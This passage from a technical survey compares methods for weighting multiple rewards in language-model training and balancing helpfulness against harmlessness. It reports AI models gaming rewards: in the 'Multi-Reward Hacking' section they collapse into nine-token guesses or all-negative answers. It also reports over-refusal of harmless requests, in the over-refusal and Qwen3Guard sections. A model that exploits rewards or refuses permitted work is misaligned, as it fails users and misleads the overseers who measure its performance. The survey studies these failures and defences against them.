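Each reward then provably improves in proportion to the length of its gradient raised to the power $p$. With $p = 1$, the gradients in the running example become (1, 0) and (0, 1), the update is (0.5, 0.5), and the rewards rise by 1 and 0.5. With $p = 2$, the update is (0.4, 0.2), and the rewards rise by 0.8 and 0.2. When two gradients are at right angles, as they are here, the $p = 2$ update always points in the same direction as a plain sum with equal weights, so GAPO can undo much of what MGDA does.

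The main experiment trained Mistral-7B to be helpful and harmless, with a separate learned model scoring each quality. The table gives the results on test prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, which also supplied the training prompts.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| Adaptive reward weights | 6.93 | 6.08 | 79.8% |
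| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
| GAPO, $p = 1$ | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |
| GAPO, $p = 2$ | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.2% |

Both versions of GAPO beat MGDA on helpfulness and harmlessness. They also beat it on prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, where GAPO with $p = 1$ scored 12.56 for helpfulness and 9.82 for harmlessness, against 10.90 and 8.22 for MGDA. The models that scored the responses were also used in training, so some of the gains could reflect reward hacking. As a separate check, GPT-4o compared the responses with those of the starting model on 129 ordinary prompts and 83 dangerous ones. It rated GAPO with $p = 1$ clearly above GAPO with $p = 2$, although their scores from the reward models were close.

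It is uncertain how much the rescaling contributed. With two rewards and $p = 1$, the rescaled gradients have the same length, so their shortest combination is always the midpoint, with weights of 0.5 each. An appendix gives an update that applies these weights to the original losses instead of the rescaled gradients. Taken literally, that would be a fixed, equally weighted sum of the losses, which the table doesn't include.

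A variant called P-GAPO lets the developer set the weights on the equal-length gradients. Li and colleagues compared it with weighted sums of the rewards at several settings. P-GAPO usually did better with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, but slightly worse with 0.2 and 0.8.

### RACO: a limited correction to the weighted sum

MGDA has no setting for how much a developer cares about each objective. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) introduced CAGrad, a compromise that starts from the average gradient and adds a correction of limited size to help whichever objective would otherwise improve least.

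*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts CAGrad to preference data. Its method, RACO, needs no reward models. For each objective, RACO computes the gradient of a DPO loss on pairs of better and worse responses, then uses these gradients to calculate its update. Two objectives can rank the same pair in opposite orders, for example when the more helpful response is also the more harmful one.

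1. Combine the gradients with the developer's weights: $g_0 = \sum_i w_i\, g_i$.
2. Find the correction weights $p_i$ that most help the objective with the smallest gain.
3. Cap each correction weight at the developer's own weight, and combine the gradients again: $G = \sum_i \min(p_i, w_i)\, g_i$.
4. Add the correction, with its size set by a constant $c$ below 1:

$$d = g_0 + c\,\lVert g_0 \rVert\, \frac{G}{\lVert G \rVert}$$

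In the running example, with equal weights and $c = 0.4$, the whole correction goes to the second reward. The update changes from (1, 0.5) to (1, 0.95), so the first reward still gains 2 and the second gains 0.95 instead of 0.5.

The cap in step 3 is RACO's addition to CAGrad. Without it, the correction can work against the developer's priorities. Chen and colleagues show this in a toy problem with weights of 0.05 and 0.95, where CAGrad gives the minor objective 0.69 of the correction weight. The cap reduces that to 0.05. After 100 steps, the losses were:

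| Method | Minor objective | Main objective | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| CAGrad | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| RACO | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

RACO protected the minor objective better than the weighted sum did, but did slightly worse on the main one. Chen and colleagues prove that RACO can only converge to points where the gradient of the weighted loss is zero, as does training on a plain weighted sum. Any lasting benefit must therefore come from reaching a better one of these points, or from stopping before convergence.

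To test RACO on helpfulness and harmlessness, researchers trained four models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, on preference pairs from the BeaverTails safety benchmark. They compared RACO with a weighted sum of DPO losses and with AMoPO, which adapts the weights on such losses. Across five weight settings, RACO gave better trade-offs according to the benchmark's own scoring models. When harmlessness had a high weight, the models trained with RACO were slightly less harmless than those trained with the alternatives but much more helpful.

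GPT-5.1 also compared the responses, with instructions to put harmlessness first. When the weight on helpfulness was 0.8, RACO won between 53% and 77% of the time, depending on the model and the rival method. With equal weights, it won between 47% and 71%. The percentages are consistent with a test of 83 prompts, so a 53% win rate would be about 44 wins and could easily be luck. RACO also has a setting that a weighted sum lacks, $c$, which Chen and colleagues tuned for each family of models, choosing values from 0.4 to 0.8.

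### Enlarging the reward when the Pareto front advances

Lu and colleagues' second method keeps the developer's weights and needs no extra gradients. After each update, it uses validation problems to check whether the new checkpoint (the model's saved state) improves on the best trade-offs so far.

The measure is *hypervolume*, the size of the region of scores that at least one result matches or beats, bounded below by a fixed reference point. With two objectives, it is an area. Suppose the reference point is (0, 0) and two checkpoints score (0.8, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.7). Their rectangles have areas of 0.32 and 0.35 and overlap by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, so the hypervolume is 0.47. A new checkpoint at (0.7, 0.6) adds a 0.2 × 0.2 square to the region, raising the hypervolume to 0.51. A checkpoint at (0.6, 0.3) adds nothing, because the checkpoint at (0.8, 0.4) beats it on both objectives.

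The method multiplies every reward in the next batch by

$$m = 0.5 + 1.5\,\tanh(\Delta \mathrm{HV})$$

where $\Delta \mathrm{HV}$ is the hypervolume that the latest checkpoint added. An increase of 0.04 gives a multiplier of 0.56, and no increase gives 0.5. Lu and colleagues chose 0.5 as the minimum because training got worse when the reward could fall to zero.

All the rewards get the same multiplier, so it doesn't change their balance. It can only make updates larger after progress and smaller when there is none. In standard GRPO it has no effect, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it.

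Lu and colleagues nevertheless report differences under GRPO. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the method changed accuracy by −0.007 to +0.018 and response length by −82 to +81 tokens, depending on the starting weights. If their code uses the standard formula, these differences show roughly how much results vary by chance.

The multiplier can have an effect with algorithms that don't rescale rewards. In tests with GRPO and two such algorithms, REINFORCE and RLOO, the method improved accuracy, length and clarity together in four of nine comparisons. With REINFORCE and accuracy-focused weights, for example, accuracy rose from 0.789 to 0.805 and length fell from 837 to 827 tokens. These figures come from the fastest-converging of three runs. With equal weights, the multipliers were larger, but accuracy and clarity got worse. Lu and colleagues suspect the larger updates were too aggressive.

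### Results for the gradient rule

Lu and colleagues tested their gradient rule on the same model and problems. Each figure is an average over the checkpoints on a run's own Pareto front.

| Algorithm | Weights | Accuracy | Tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Equal | 0.830 | 861 | 0.960 |
| GRPO | Gradient rule | 0.836 | 650 | 0.980 |
| REINFORCE | Equal | 0.760 | 1,336 | 0.850 |
| REINFORCE | Gradient rule | 0.802 | 1,202 | 0.868 |
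| RLOO | Equal | 0.820 | 847 | 0.937 |
| RLOO | Gradient rule | 0.820 | 701 | 0.980 |

The rule shortened responses in every case without lowering accuracy. Under GRPO, it reached its Pareto front sooner, after 63 steps on average compared with 72 for fixed weights. The accuracy gain under GRPO is too small to mean much, but the 211-token reduction is much larger than the differences in the hypervolume experiment.

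However, the fixed-weight runs may have been a weak baseline. For this experiment, Lu and colleagues used a decaying learning rate and effectively turned off clipping, because their derivation requires the combined gradient to be a weighted sum of the separate ones. In the hypervolume experiment, which used a constant learning rate and ordinary clipping, GRPO with equal weights reached an accuracy of 0.832 with only 687 tokens. Fixed efficiency-focused weights reached an accuracy of 0.837, a length of 650 tokens and a clarity of 0.970, almost exactly matching the gradient rule's results.

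The weights don't explain the shorter responses either. During training, the rule cut the weight on conciseness from a third to about 0.2 and moved most of the difference to accuracy, which would normally make responses longer. A fixed-weight run with half the weight on accuracy and a quarter on conciseness averaged 831 tokens, so either the timing of the changes mattered or the shorter responses were due to chance.

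A fairer test by Lu and colleagues gives some support for their two methods. They trained Qwen3-8B to write database queries that were correct and resistant to malicious input, using the same constant learning rate for every method. Both methods gave better trade-offs than fixed weights, and the gradient rule did best.

Neither method helped much on Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two models on which shorter responses consistently came with lower accuracy. Changing the weights only changes how the objectives' gradients are combined. If every combination that shortens responses also lowers accuracy, the developer has to decide which objective matters more.

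### The price of separate gradients

A gradient rule needs a backward pass through the model for each reward, while an ordinary update needs only one in total. With three rewards, that means two extra passes, or three if the final update needs its own. Lu and colleagues reduced the computation by measuring gradients only in layers 10 to 25. This saves memory, but the time saved is limited because each backward pass still has to go through all the layers above layer 10. Training took 24 hours on eight H200 GPUs, compared with 14 hours for the hypervolume method. In the SAW experiments, the same gradient rule more than doubled the time per step.

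GAPO chooses its reward weights using only the last layer's gradients. This takes much less compute because the separate backward passes can stop there. However, the gradients of two rewards may agree in the last layer but conflict in earlier layers, and the weights would not account for that conflict.

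## Balancing helpfulness against harmlessness

Researchers tested GAPO and RACO, the gradient methods described above, mainly on helpfulness and harmlessness. Unlike correctness and brevity, these two rewards conflict sharply on some prompts and hardly at all on others. A weight that suits dangerous requests can therefore teach a model to refuse harmless ones.

### Where the conflict comes from

When a user asks for three tips for staying healthy, a response can be both fully helpful and fully harmless. Almost any response would be harmless, so the harmlessness reward barely varies within a group of sampled responses, and helpfulness determines the update. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example at the other extreme, in which a user asks how to become a serial killer. A detailed plan would be more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful, so the two rewards rank the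 responses in opposite orders.

Many requests lie between these extremes. A *dual-use* question has both legitimate and dangerous uses, and a general answer can be helpful and safe even when a detailed one would be unsafe. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows that a model that has learned only when to refuse can handle such questions badly. OpenAI's o3 gave a full technical answer to a question about igniting a firework compound from a distance, but refused a reworded version that asked for the same information and sounded more suspicious.

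In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) measured the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. They collected people's choices between pairs of responses, some judged on helpfulness and some on harmfulness, and trained reward models on different mixtures of the two. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness choices predicted the harmlessness choices much less accurately than the 50% expected from guessing, and the reverse was also true. Each model had therefore learned a preference that was systematically wrong for the other quality.

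This result exaggerates how often helpfulness and harmlessness conflict in ordinary use, because the harmlessness data came from people trying to provoke harmful responses. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data learned both preferences. Bai and colleagues suggest that these models first recognise the kind of prompt and then apply the matching standard, and that larger models do this better. When the researchers raised the weight on the harmlessness data from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. Part of the apparent conflict therefore comes from the reward model failing to tell prompts apart, and a better reward model can reduce it.

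### How a safety reward produces over-refusal

*Over-refusal* means declining a harmless request because it looks unsafe. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, quote a clear case in which a user asked Llama 2 how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). The model replied that it could not help to harm "any living being, including a Python process".

A model can easily earn a harmlessness reward by refusing. Bai and colleagues note that answering a harmful request with "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a very good score, so the model only has to learn to recognise harmful requests. If nothing penalises refusals of harmless requests, the model can refuse everything without learning to tell the two apart.

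Suppose a model writes four responses to the Python question, two that answer it and two that refuse. An oversensitive safety model scores the answers 0.9 and the refusals 1.0. A helpfulness model scores the answers 0.8 and the refusals 0.1.

| Weight on harmlessness | Total for an answer | Total for a refusal | GRPO advantage of an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.55 | +1 |
| 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.82 | +1 |
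| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.91 | −1 |

Training favours the refusals once the weight on harmlessness passes 0.875. The totals in the last row differ by only 0.02, but GRPO divides by their spread, so the update pushes towards refusing as strongly as the first row's update pushes towards answering.

Normalising each reward separately, as GDPO does, lowers the harmlessness weight above which the model learns to refuse. The safety model's small error is scaled up to a gap between −1 and +1, the same size as the large difference in helpfulness. If the two rewards have equal weights, these differences cancel and the model learns nothing from the question. With any larger weight on harmlessness, it learns to refuse.

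The mix of training prompts has a similar effect. In an early Anthropic run, the harmlessness score rose to the top of the range found in the data, while helpfulness still had room to improve. Bai and colleagues expected such a model to be very hard to provoke but not very helpful. They partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests.

### Designs from 2022 to 2024

Anthropic's 2022 training combined helpfulness and harmlessness in a single reward model. The policy was trained only on that model's score, so the balance depended on the mixture of comparisons and prompts. The resulting assistant was much harder to provoke into harmful responses than one trained only for helpfulness, and *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, describes it as "significantly more harmless". People preferred the responses of a version trained on regularly updated feedback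 to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, although Bai and colleagues caution that this may not hold for real tasks.

The weakness came from the data on harmful conversations, for which crowdworkers picked the *worse* of two responses. Their choices showed the model what to avoid but not what a good reply would look like. Bai and colleagues wanted a model that could explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it, which they called "hostage negotiation". They proposed asking people to pick the best response instead.

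Meta's Llama 2 (2023) used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety and switched between them:

$$r = \begin{cases} r_{\text{safe}} & \text{if the prompt is safety-related or } r_{\text{safe}} < 0.15 \\ r_{\text{help}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Meta then rescaled the result before training. Under this rule, a response to an ordinary question gets its helpfulness score unless the safety model rates it clearly unsafe. On prompts marked as safety-related, the helpfulness score is ignored, so a curt refusal gets the same reward as a considerate one if both are equally safe.

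In an outside audit, Al Hasan and Biswas tested the 7B Llama 2 chat model on OR-Bench, a set of prompts that mostly look unsafe but are harmless, and XSTest, which pairs safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording. The model complied with none of the harmful prompts in either set, but it refused 10.4% of the harmless ones in OR-Bench and 9.8% in XSTest. These figures reflect all of Llama 2's training, not just the switching rule.

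Safe RLHF treats harmlessness as a limit. Dai and colleagues trained a reward model for helpfulness and a *cost model* for harm, which gives harmful responses a positive score and harmless ones a negative score. An ordinary preference model only ranks responses, whereas this one has a dividing line at zero. The policy then solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[r_{\text{help}}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] + d \le 0$$

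where $d$ sets how strict the limit is, and a Lagrange multiplier adapts the weight on cost during training.

Judging helpfulness and safety separately was also easier for people. Annotators agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

After three rounds of data collection and training, the share of harmful responses from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also rated the trained model much more helpful, which matters because a model that refused everything would have an even lower share of harmful responses. Each round added new prompts and annotations, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the multiplier. A comparison with seven fixed weights tests the multiplier's effect more directly. The highest and lowest weights favoured one quality at the expense of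 the other, and the two moderate ones still improved the model less than Safe RLHF did.

The limit applies to the average cost, because Dai and colleagues found it impractical to enforce a limit on every possible response. With $d = 0$, nine responses with a cost of −1 offset one with a cost of +9, so a model can meet the limit and still occasionally produce a very harmful response.

OpenAI's rule-based rewards returned to addition. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues split a safety policy into specific checks, such as whether a response refuses or sounds judgemental. A language model grades each check $\phi_i$, and training uses

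$$r = r_{\text{help}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

The method lets a developer penalise unnecessary or preachy refusals directly, instead of relying on a general safety score to reflect them. It reached an F1 score of 97.1, against 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback. The score combines the share of responses that were not unsafe with the share that were not over-refusals, so a model can't score well by refusing everything.

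### Safe completions

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on replacing bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. OpenAI adopted this approach for GPT-5 under the name *safe completions*.

The training reward is a product:

$$r = h \times s$$

Here $s$ is a safety score from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance with the policy, with intermediate values for borderline cases. The helpfulness score $h$, also from 0 to 1, measures how well a response either does what the user asked or helps indirectly by explaining a refusal and offering useful alternatives.

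These invented scores for a dual-use question show the effect:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Equally weighted sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full operational detail | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Bare refusal | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Refusal with reasons and alternatives | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| General guidance without the dangerous detail | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.63 |

Because the two rewards are multiplied, a zero on either makes the total zero, so a completely useless refusal scores no higher than a dangerous answer. The credit for indirect help is therefore essential. If the helpfulness model gave every refusal a zero, training would not favor refusing over causing serious harm.

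Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the version trained with safe completions was safer on dual-use questions and about equally safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. It was also slightly more helpful on harmless and dual-use prompts. On malicious prompts, its helpfulness score was more than a point higher on a scale from 1 to 4.

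Much of that last gain follows from the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1, safety information 2, and concrete alternatives 3, so a model trained to add information and alternatives will score higher. The average also leaves out unsafe responses. Human reviewers' ratings, made without seeing OpenAI's policy, are better evidence. The reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%, and rated the rest as ties.

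The remaining failures also tended to be milder. Among the unsafe responses to questions about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's, but these models differ in much more than their safety training. In the controlled comparison, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe on malicious requests. The two models in that comparison were also trained on different supervised examples before reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show how much multiplying the rewards contributed.

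### From a safety-only reward to a hybrid one

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) shows what happens when safety is the only reward. Alibaba's Qwen team trained Qwen3-4B on harmful prompts, using a separate model, Qwen3Guard, to check both its reasoning and its answer. The safety-only reward was 1 if both were safe and 0 otherwise. The hybrid reward added a helpfulness model's score, $h$, and a penalty for refusing:

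$$r = \begin{cases} \min(-10,\ h) & \text{if the reasoning or answer is unsafe} \\ \min(-5,\ h) & \text{if the answer is a refusal} \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A refusal gets a reward of at most −5, and an unsafe response gets at most −10, so the model usually gets the highest reward by giving a safe response that isn't a refusal.

The team tested each version with and without written reasoning, or "thinking", and used two other models to judge safety.

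| Mode | Reward | Safe, Qwen3-235B judge | Safe, WildGuard judge | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without thinking | None (before training) | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Without thinking | Safety only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Without thinking | Hybrid | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |
| With thinking | None (before training) | 43.8% | 59.0% | 6.5% |
| With thinking | Safety only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 95.2% |
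| With thinking | Hybrid | 83.4% | 97.4% | 6.2% |

Most of these refusals were of harmful prompts, because the test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and only 210 harmless ones. But a refusal rate of 96.6% over the whole set means about 2,135 refusals. Even if the model refused every harmful prompt, it also refused about 135 of the harmless ones, or 64%.

The hybrid reward almost eliminated refusals, but how much it reduced safety depends on the judge. When the model answered without thinking, about one response in 50 was unsafe according to WildGuard, and about one in seven according to Qwen3-235B. Results on other abilities were mixed. The hybrid version won more often than the original on Arena-Hard, a test of general helpfulness, but with thinking it scored 51.2% on the science questions of GPQA, down from 55.9%. The experiment introduced the helpfulness score and the refusal penalty together,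 so their separate effects are unknown.

In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) reduced over-refusal by giving a model's reasoning and its final answer different rewards on harmful prompts. Their 1.5B model scored 0.930 on a combined measure of resistance to attacks and willingness to answer harmless prompts, compared with 0.892 for a version rewarded only for its final answer. The measure is a quadratic mean, which slightly favours uneven results. Scores of 100% on one quality and 80% on the other give 0.906, while 90% on both gives 0.900.

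### Whether the trade-off is unavoidable

Two findings from 2026 seem to conflict on whether a developer must give up helpfulness to gain safety. Al Hasan and Biswas measured how often 21 open models refused harmless prompts and how often they complied with harmful ones. On OR-Bench, the correlation between the two rates was −0.03. The correlation would be strongly negative if models could avoid harm only by refusing more harmless prompts.

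| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.17% | 0.00% |

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends heavily on Airavata, an Indian model that did badly on both measures. Among the other 20 models, the correlation is −0.40. The rates of harmful compliance are also uncertain. Al Hasan and Biswas used two language models as judges, and the judges' estimates had a correlation of 0.99 for over-refusal but only 0.36 for harmful compliance.

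At least on this benchmark, a model can be safe without refusing many harmless prompts. Qwen-2.5-32B almost never refused a harmless prompt and never complied with a harmful one. Only two models refused harmless prompts less often, and both complied with more than 13% of the harmful prompts.

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) reports the opposing result. Plaut studied agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks, on 144 simulated tasks that were mostly legitimate but risky. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't specify the new dose. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B guessed a dose and entered it, scoring 3 out of 3 for helpfulness but 1 out of 3 for safety. After safety training, it asked for the dose and scored 2 for helpfulness and 3 for safety.

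Plaut used DPO to train four models for safety, for helpfulness, for one and then the other, or for both at once. Across these runs, the more a model gained in safety, the more it lost in helpfulness. A straight line explained 77% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.77$), and training for both at once only produced another point near that line.

Both findings can hold because they compare different things. Al Hasan and Biswas compared finished models from different developers, while Plaut compared different ways of training the same models. Suppose a developer trains a weak model and a strong one, each with two different weights on safety:

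| Model | Weight on safety | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Low | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Weak | High | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Strong | Low | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Strong | High | 0.9 | 0.6 |

For each model, a gain of 0.3 in safety comes with a loss of 0.3 in helpfulness. Yet the correlation across all four results is exactly zero, because the strong model's advantage on both measures offsets the trade-off within each model.

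Plaut's own data contain the same contrast, so the difference between chatbots and agents can't be the whole explanation. Safety and helpfulness were almost unrelated ($R^2 = 0.01$) in the task records used to build the training data, which came from 27 models. Noise in the scores for single tasks could hide a relationship, but the models' average scores show no negative relationship either. Under one of the two evaluators, average safety and average helpfulness have a correlation of about +0.4 across the models that Plaut had not trained. GPT-5.1 scored 2.60 for helpfulness and 2.51 for safety, while the four models Plaut chose to train scored between 1.39 and 1.74 for safety.

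The audit therefore suggests that the trade-off isn't a fixed law for all models, but it doesn't show how to improve on both measures. Plaut's result suggests that changing the weights or the order of training may only move a particular model along its existing trade-off. The order did matter in these experiments. On average, 84% of the gain from safety training remained after later helpfulness training, whereas almost none of the gain from helpfulness training remained after later safety training.

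Plaut's experiment doesn't establish that the trade-off was unavoidable, even for those four models. When training for both qualities, Plaut used only pairs of responses whose average scores differed by at least 2 points on the scale from 0 to 3. A complete refusal typically scores 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, an average of 1.5. No score on the scale is 2 points away from that, so such refusals could not appear in the training pairs. A reckless completion typically averages 1.5 to 2, so it could appear only as the better response. The models were therefore given no examples in which a careful, useful response was preferred to either kind. Plaut also notes that the combined dataset was small and that another training method might do better.

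### A goal to trade or a limit to meet

A developer can treat harmlessness as one goal among several, as GAPO and RACO do, or as a constraint the model must meet, as in Safe RLHF. Suppose checkpoint A scores 0.90 for helpfulness and responds harmfully to 3% of dangerous prompts, while checkpoint B scores 0.80 and responds harmfully to 0.5%. If the developer subtracts twice the harmful response rate from the helpfulness score, A scores higher, at 0.84 to B's 0.79. If the developer instead limits the harmful response rate to 1%, only B is acceptable.

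The argument for trading helpfulness against harmlessness is that harms vary in severity and refusals can do harm too. A strict limit would rule out a large gain in helpfulness if it came with a tiny increase in mildly offensive text. Plaut gives the example of an agent asked to send firefighters to a burning building, where refusing could be one of the least safe responses. A weighted sum can take such downsides into account, and it keeps rewarding improvements in safety after the model has reached an acceptable level. If the model can't meet a strict limit, the multiplier grows until safety dominates training, as described earlier.

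The argument for a limit is that a weight sets how much helpfulness makes up for serious harm, and few developers could defend a particular number. The right weight also changes as the model improves. In the example, the penalty must exceed 4 times the harmful rate for B to score higher than A. If A's helpfulness rose to 0.95 with no change in harm, the penalty would have to exceed 6 times the rate. A limit of 1% on the harmful rate would rule out A in both cases, and outsiders could check whether the released model meets it.

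That check is only as reliable as the measurement it uses. On ToxiGen, a set of prompts about hateful language, Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B complied harmfully 0.11% of the time according to one judge and 1.12% according to the other. Whether the model meets a 1% limit therefore depends on the judge, so a developer has to specify the judge and the test prompts along with the limit.

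A limit on harm is easier to defend for severe harms, such as detailed help with biological weapons, and it should cover the worst responses as well as the average. For mild or disputed harms, trading harmlessness against helpfulness makes more sense. OpenAI's product of rewards does some of both, since a severe violation cancels the whole reward and a borderline one only reduces it. A developer who limits harm can also limit refusals of harmless prompts, so that the model can't meet the first limit simply by refusing.

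## How reweighting goes wrong

Rules that set reward weights from scores are only as reliable as those scores, just as a limit on harm is only as reliable as the judge that measures it. These rules can give more weight to a reward that the model is exploiting, or to one that a faulty grader scores too low. They can also let the model lose a skill it has mastered, or override priorities that the developer set on purpose.

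### More weight on a reward the model can exploit

Models can easily earn some rewards without doing the task. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained models on hard maths problems with a reward for correctness and a second, easier reward. One version of the second reward was a reasonable incentive for brevity, given when a response stayed under 200 tokens. The other was deliberately flawed and rewarded any negative final answer, although only about 5% of the correct answers were negative.

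The table gives the share of problems that each model solved at least once in four attempts, after 500 steps of GRPO. The last row shows results for the defence Li and colleagues propose.

| Training reward | Qwen3-1.7B, brevity | Qwen3-1.7B, negative answers | Qwen3-4B, brevity | Qwen3-4B, negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 48.1% | 48.1% | 63.4% | 63.4% |
| Equal weights | 13.8% | 2.6% | 22.0% | 4.1% |
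| 0.9 on correctness, 0.1 on the other | 20.2% | 4.0% | 21.3% | 61.6% |
| Minimum of the two | 14.2% | 38.7% | 21.9% | 5.1% |
| Lagrange multiplier | 14.0% | 3.5% | 22.2% | 4.0% |
| Trust-Anchored Gating | 45.3% | 49.4% | 58.1% | 63.2% |

With equal weights and the brevity reward, both models ended up writing nine-token responses that contained little more than a guess. With the flawed reward, nearly every answer was negative. Normalising each reward separately, as MO-GRPO does, didn't help. A weak KL penalty didn't prevent the collapse either, and a strong one stopped the models from learning much.

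Lowering the weight on the negative-answer reward delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Li and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the 1.7B model, and every run ended with almost 100% negative answers and an accuracy of 2% to 3%, compared with 31% for the correctness reward alone.

The 4B model with a weight of 0.1 is an exception, since it finished with no more negative answers than usual. That weight may have been safe for this model, or the run may have ended before the problem appeared. A 30B model trained with equal weights matched the accuracy of correctness-only training for most of its run, but then its accuracy fell to 4.4%.

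A simple model of the choice shows why a low weight can fail. Suppose the policy can either take a shortcut or work on the problem. The shortcut always earns the easy reward and is correct with probability $\eta$. Working earns both rewards with probability $\eta$ and, when it doesn't, still gives a correct answer with probability $\rho$. With a weight of 1 on correctness and $w$ on the easy reward, the average totals are

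$$\text{shortcut: } \eta + w, \qquad \text{work: } \eta + (1-\eta)\rho + w\eta$$

The shortcut scores higher whenever $w$ is greater than $\rho$. With equal weights, $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the shortcut scores 1.10 and working scores 1.01, even though working gives a correct answer 91% of the time and the shortcut only 10%. Li and colleagues prove that an idealised version of GRPO with equal weights then converges to the shortcut from any starting policy.

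That result is not very surprising, because the shortcut earns more of the reward that the developer specified. The bigger problem is that a weight below $\rho$ should be safe but often isn't under GRPO. When no response in a group is correct, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight, as in the earlier example of four wrong answers. Li and colleagues calculated that with $\rho = 0.3$ and $\eta = 0$, the shortcut wins even with a weight of 0.001 when the policy starts out taking the shortcut 60% of the time and working 10% of the time.

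Without the division, the threshold returns to $\rho$. However, when Li and colleagues trained real models without the division, they used only equal weights, so they didn't test whether removing it makes a small weight safe.

They also didn't test rules that set weights from reward statistics, but these could make matters worse. Before training, the 1.7B model answered correctly 6.8% of the time and gave a negative answer 0.7% of the time. SAW gives more weight to rarely earned rewards, so with GDPO it would initially give the flawed reward 76% of the weight.

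Lowering an easy reward's weight after it has come to dominate training may be too late. In the Lagrangian runs, the constraint required at least half the responses to earn the easy reward. Once the model exceeded that share, the multiplier fell to zero within about 20 steps, and training continued on correctness alone. The 1.7B model still finished with 100% short responses and 12.7% accuracy, likely because it had stopped writing worked solutions and the correctness reward could reinforce only lucky guesses.

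The warning sign is an easy reward that climbs towards its maximum before correctness starts to fall. The combined score doesn't reveal the problem because it keeps rising. Checking response lengths and reading a few sample outputs would have exposed the nine-token guesses immediately.

### Trust-Anchored Gating

The defence, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), pays the easy reward only when the response also earns a trusted reward, the "anchor". For one anchor and one other reward,

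$$r = r_{\text{anchor}} \times \frac{1 + \lambda\, r_{\text{other}}}{1 + \lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a wrong answer gets 0, a correct long one gets 0.5 and a correct short one gets 1. Under GRPO, this is equivalent to the gating that Liu and colleagues tested, because the two rewards differ only by a constant factor. The half credit matters because the minimum gives a correct long answer nothing, which leaves only short correct answers to reward, and a model can get some of those by guessing.

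TAG adds a way to choose the anchor. Li and colleagues train a copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps, then measure how far each copy has moved from the starting model, using the KL divergence per token of the copy's own responses. The reward that moves the model least becomes the anchor, on the reasoning that exploiting a reward usually requires responses the starting model would almost never write. On the 1.7B model, the divergence was 0.29 for correctness and 3.47 for brevity. Across all the maths and programming tests on the two smaller Qwen models, the second reward moved the model 2.8 to 23 times as far as correctness did.

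This test could choose badly in other settings. A reward the model never earns produces no updates, so it would move the model least and become the anchor. Gating on it would then leave the model nothing to learn from. A reward the model has already mastered might also become the anchor. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small movement doesn't guarantee that a reward matches the true goal. Most developers know which reward matters most and can make it the anchor without this test.

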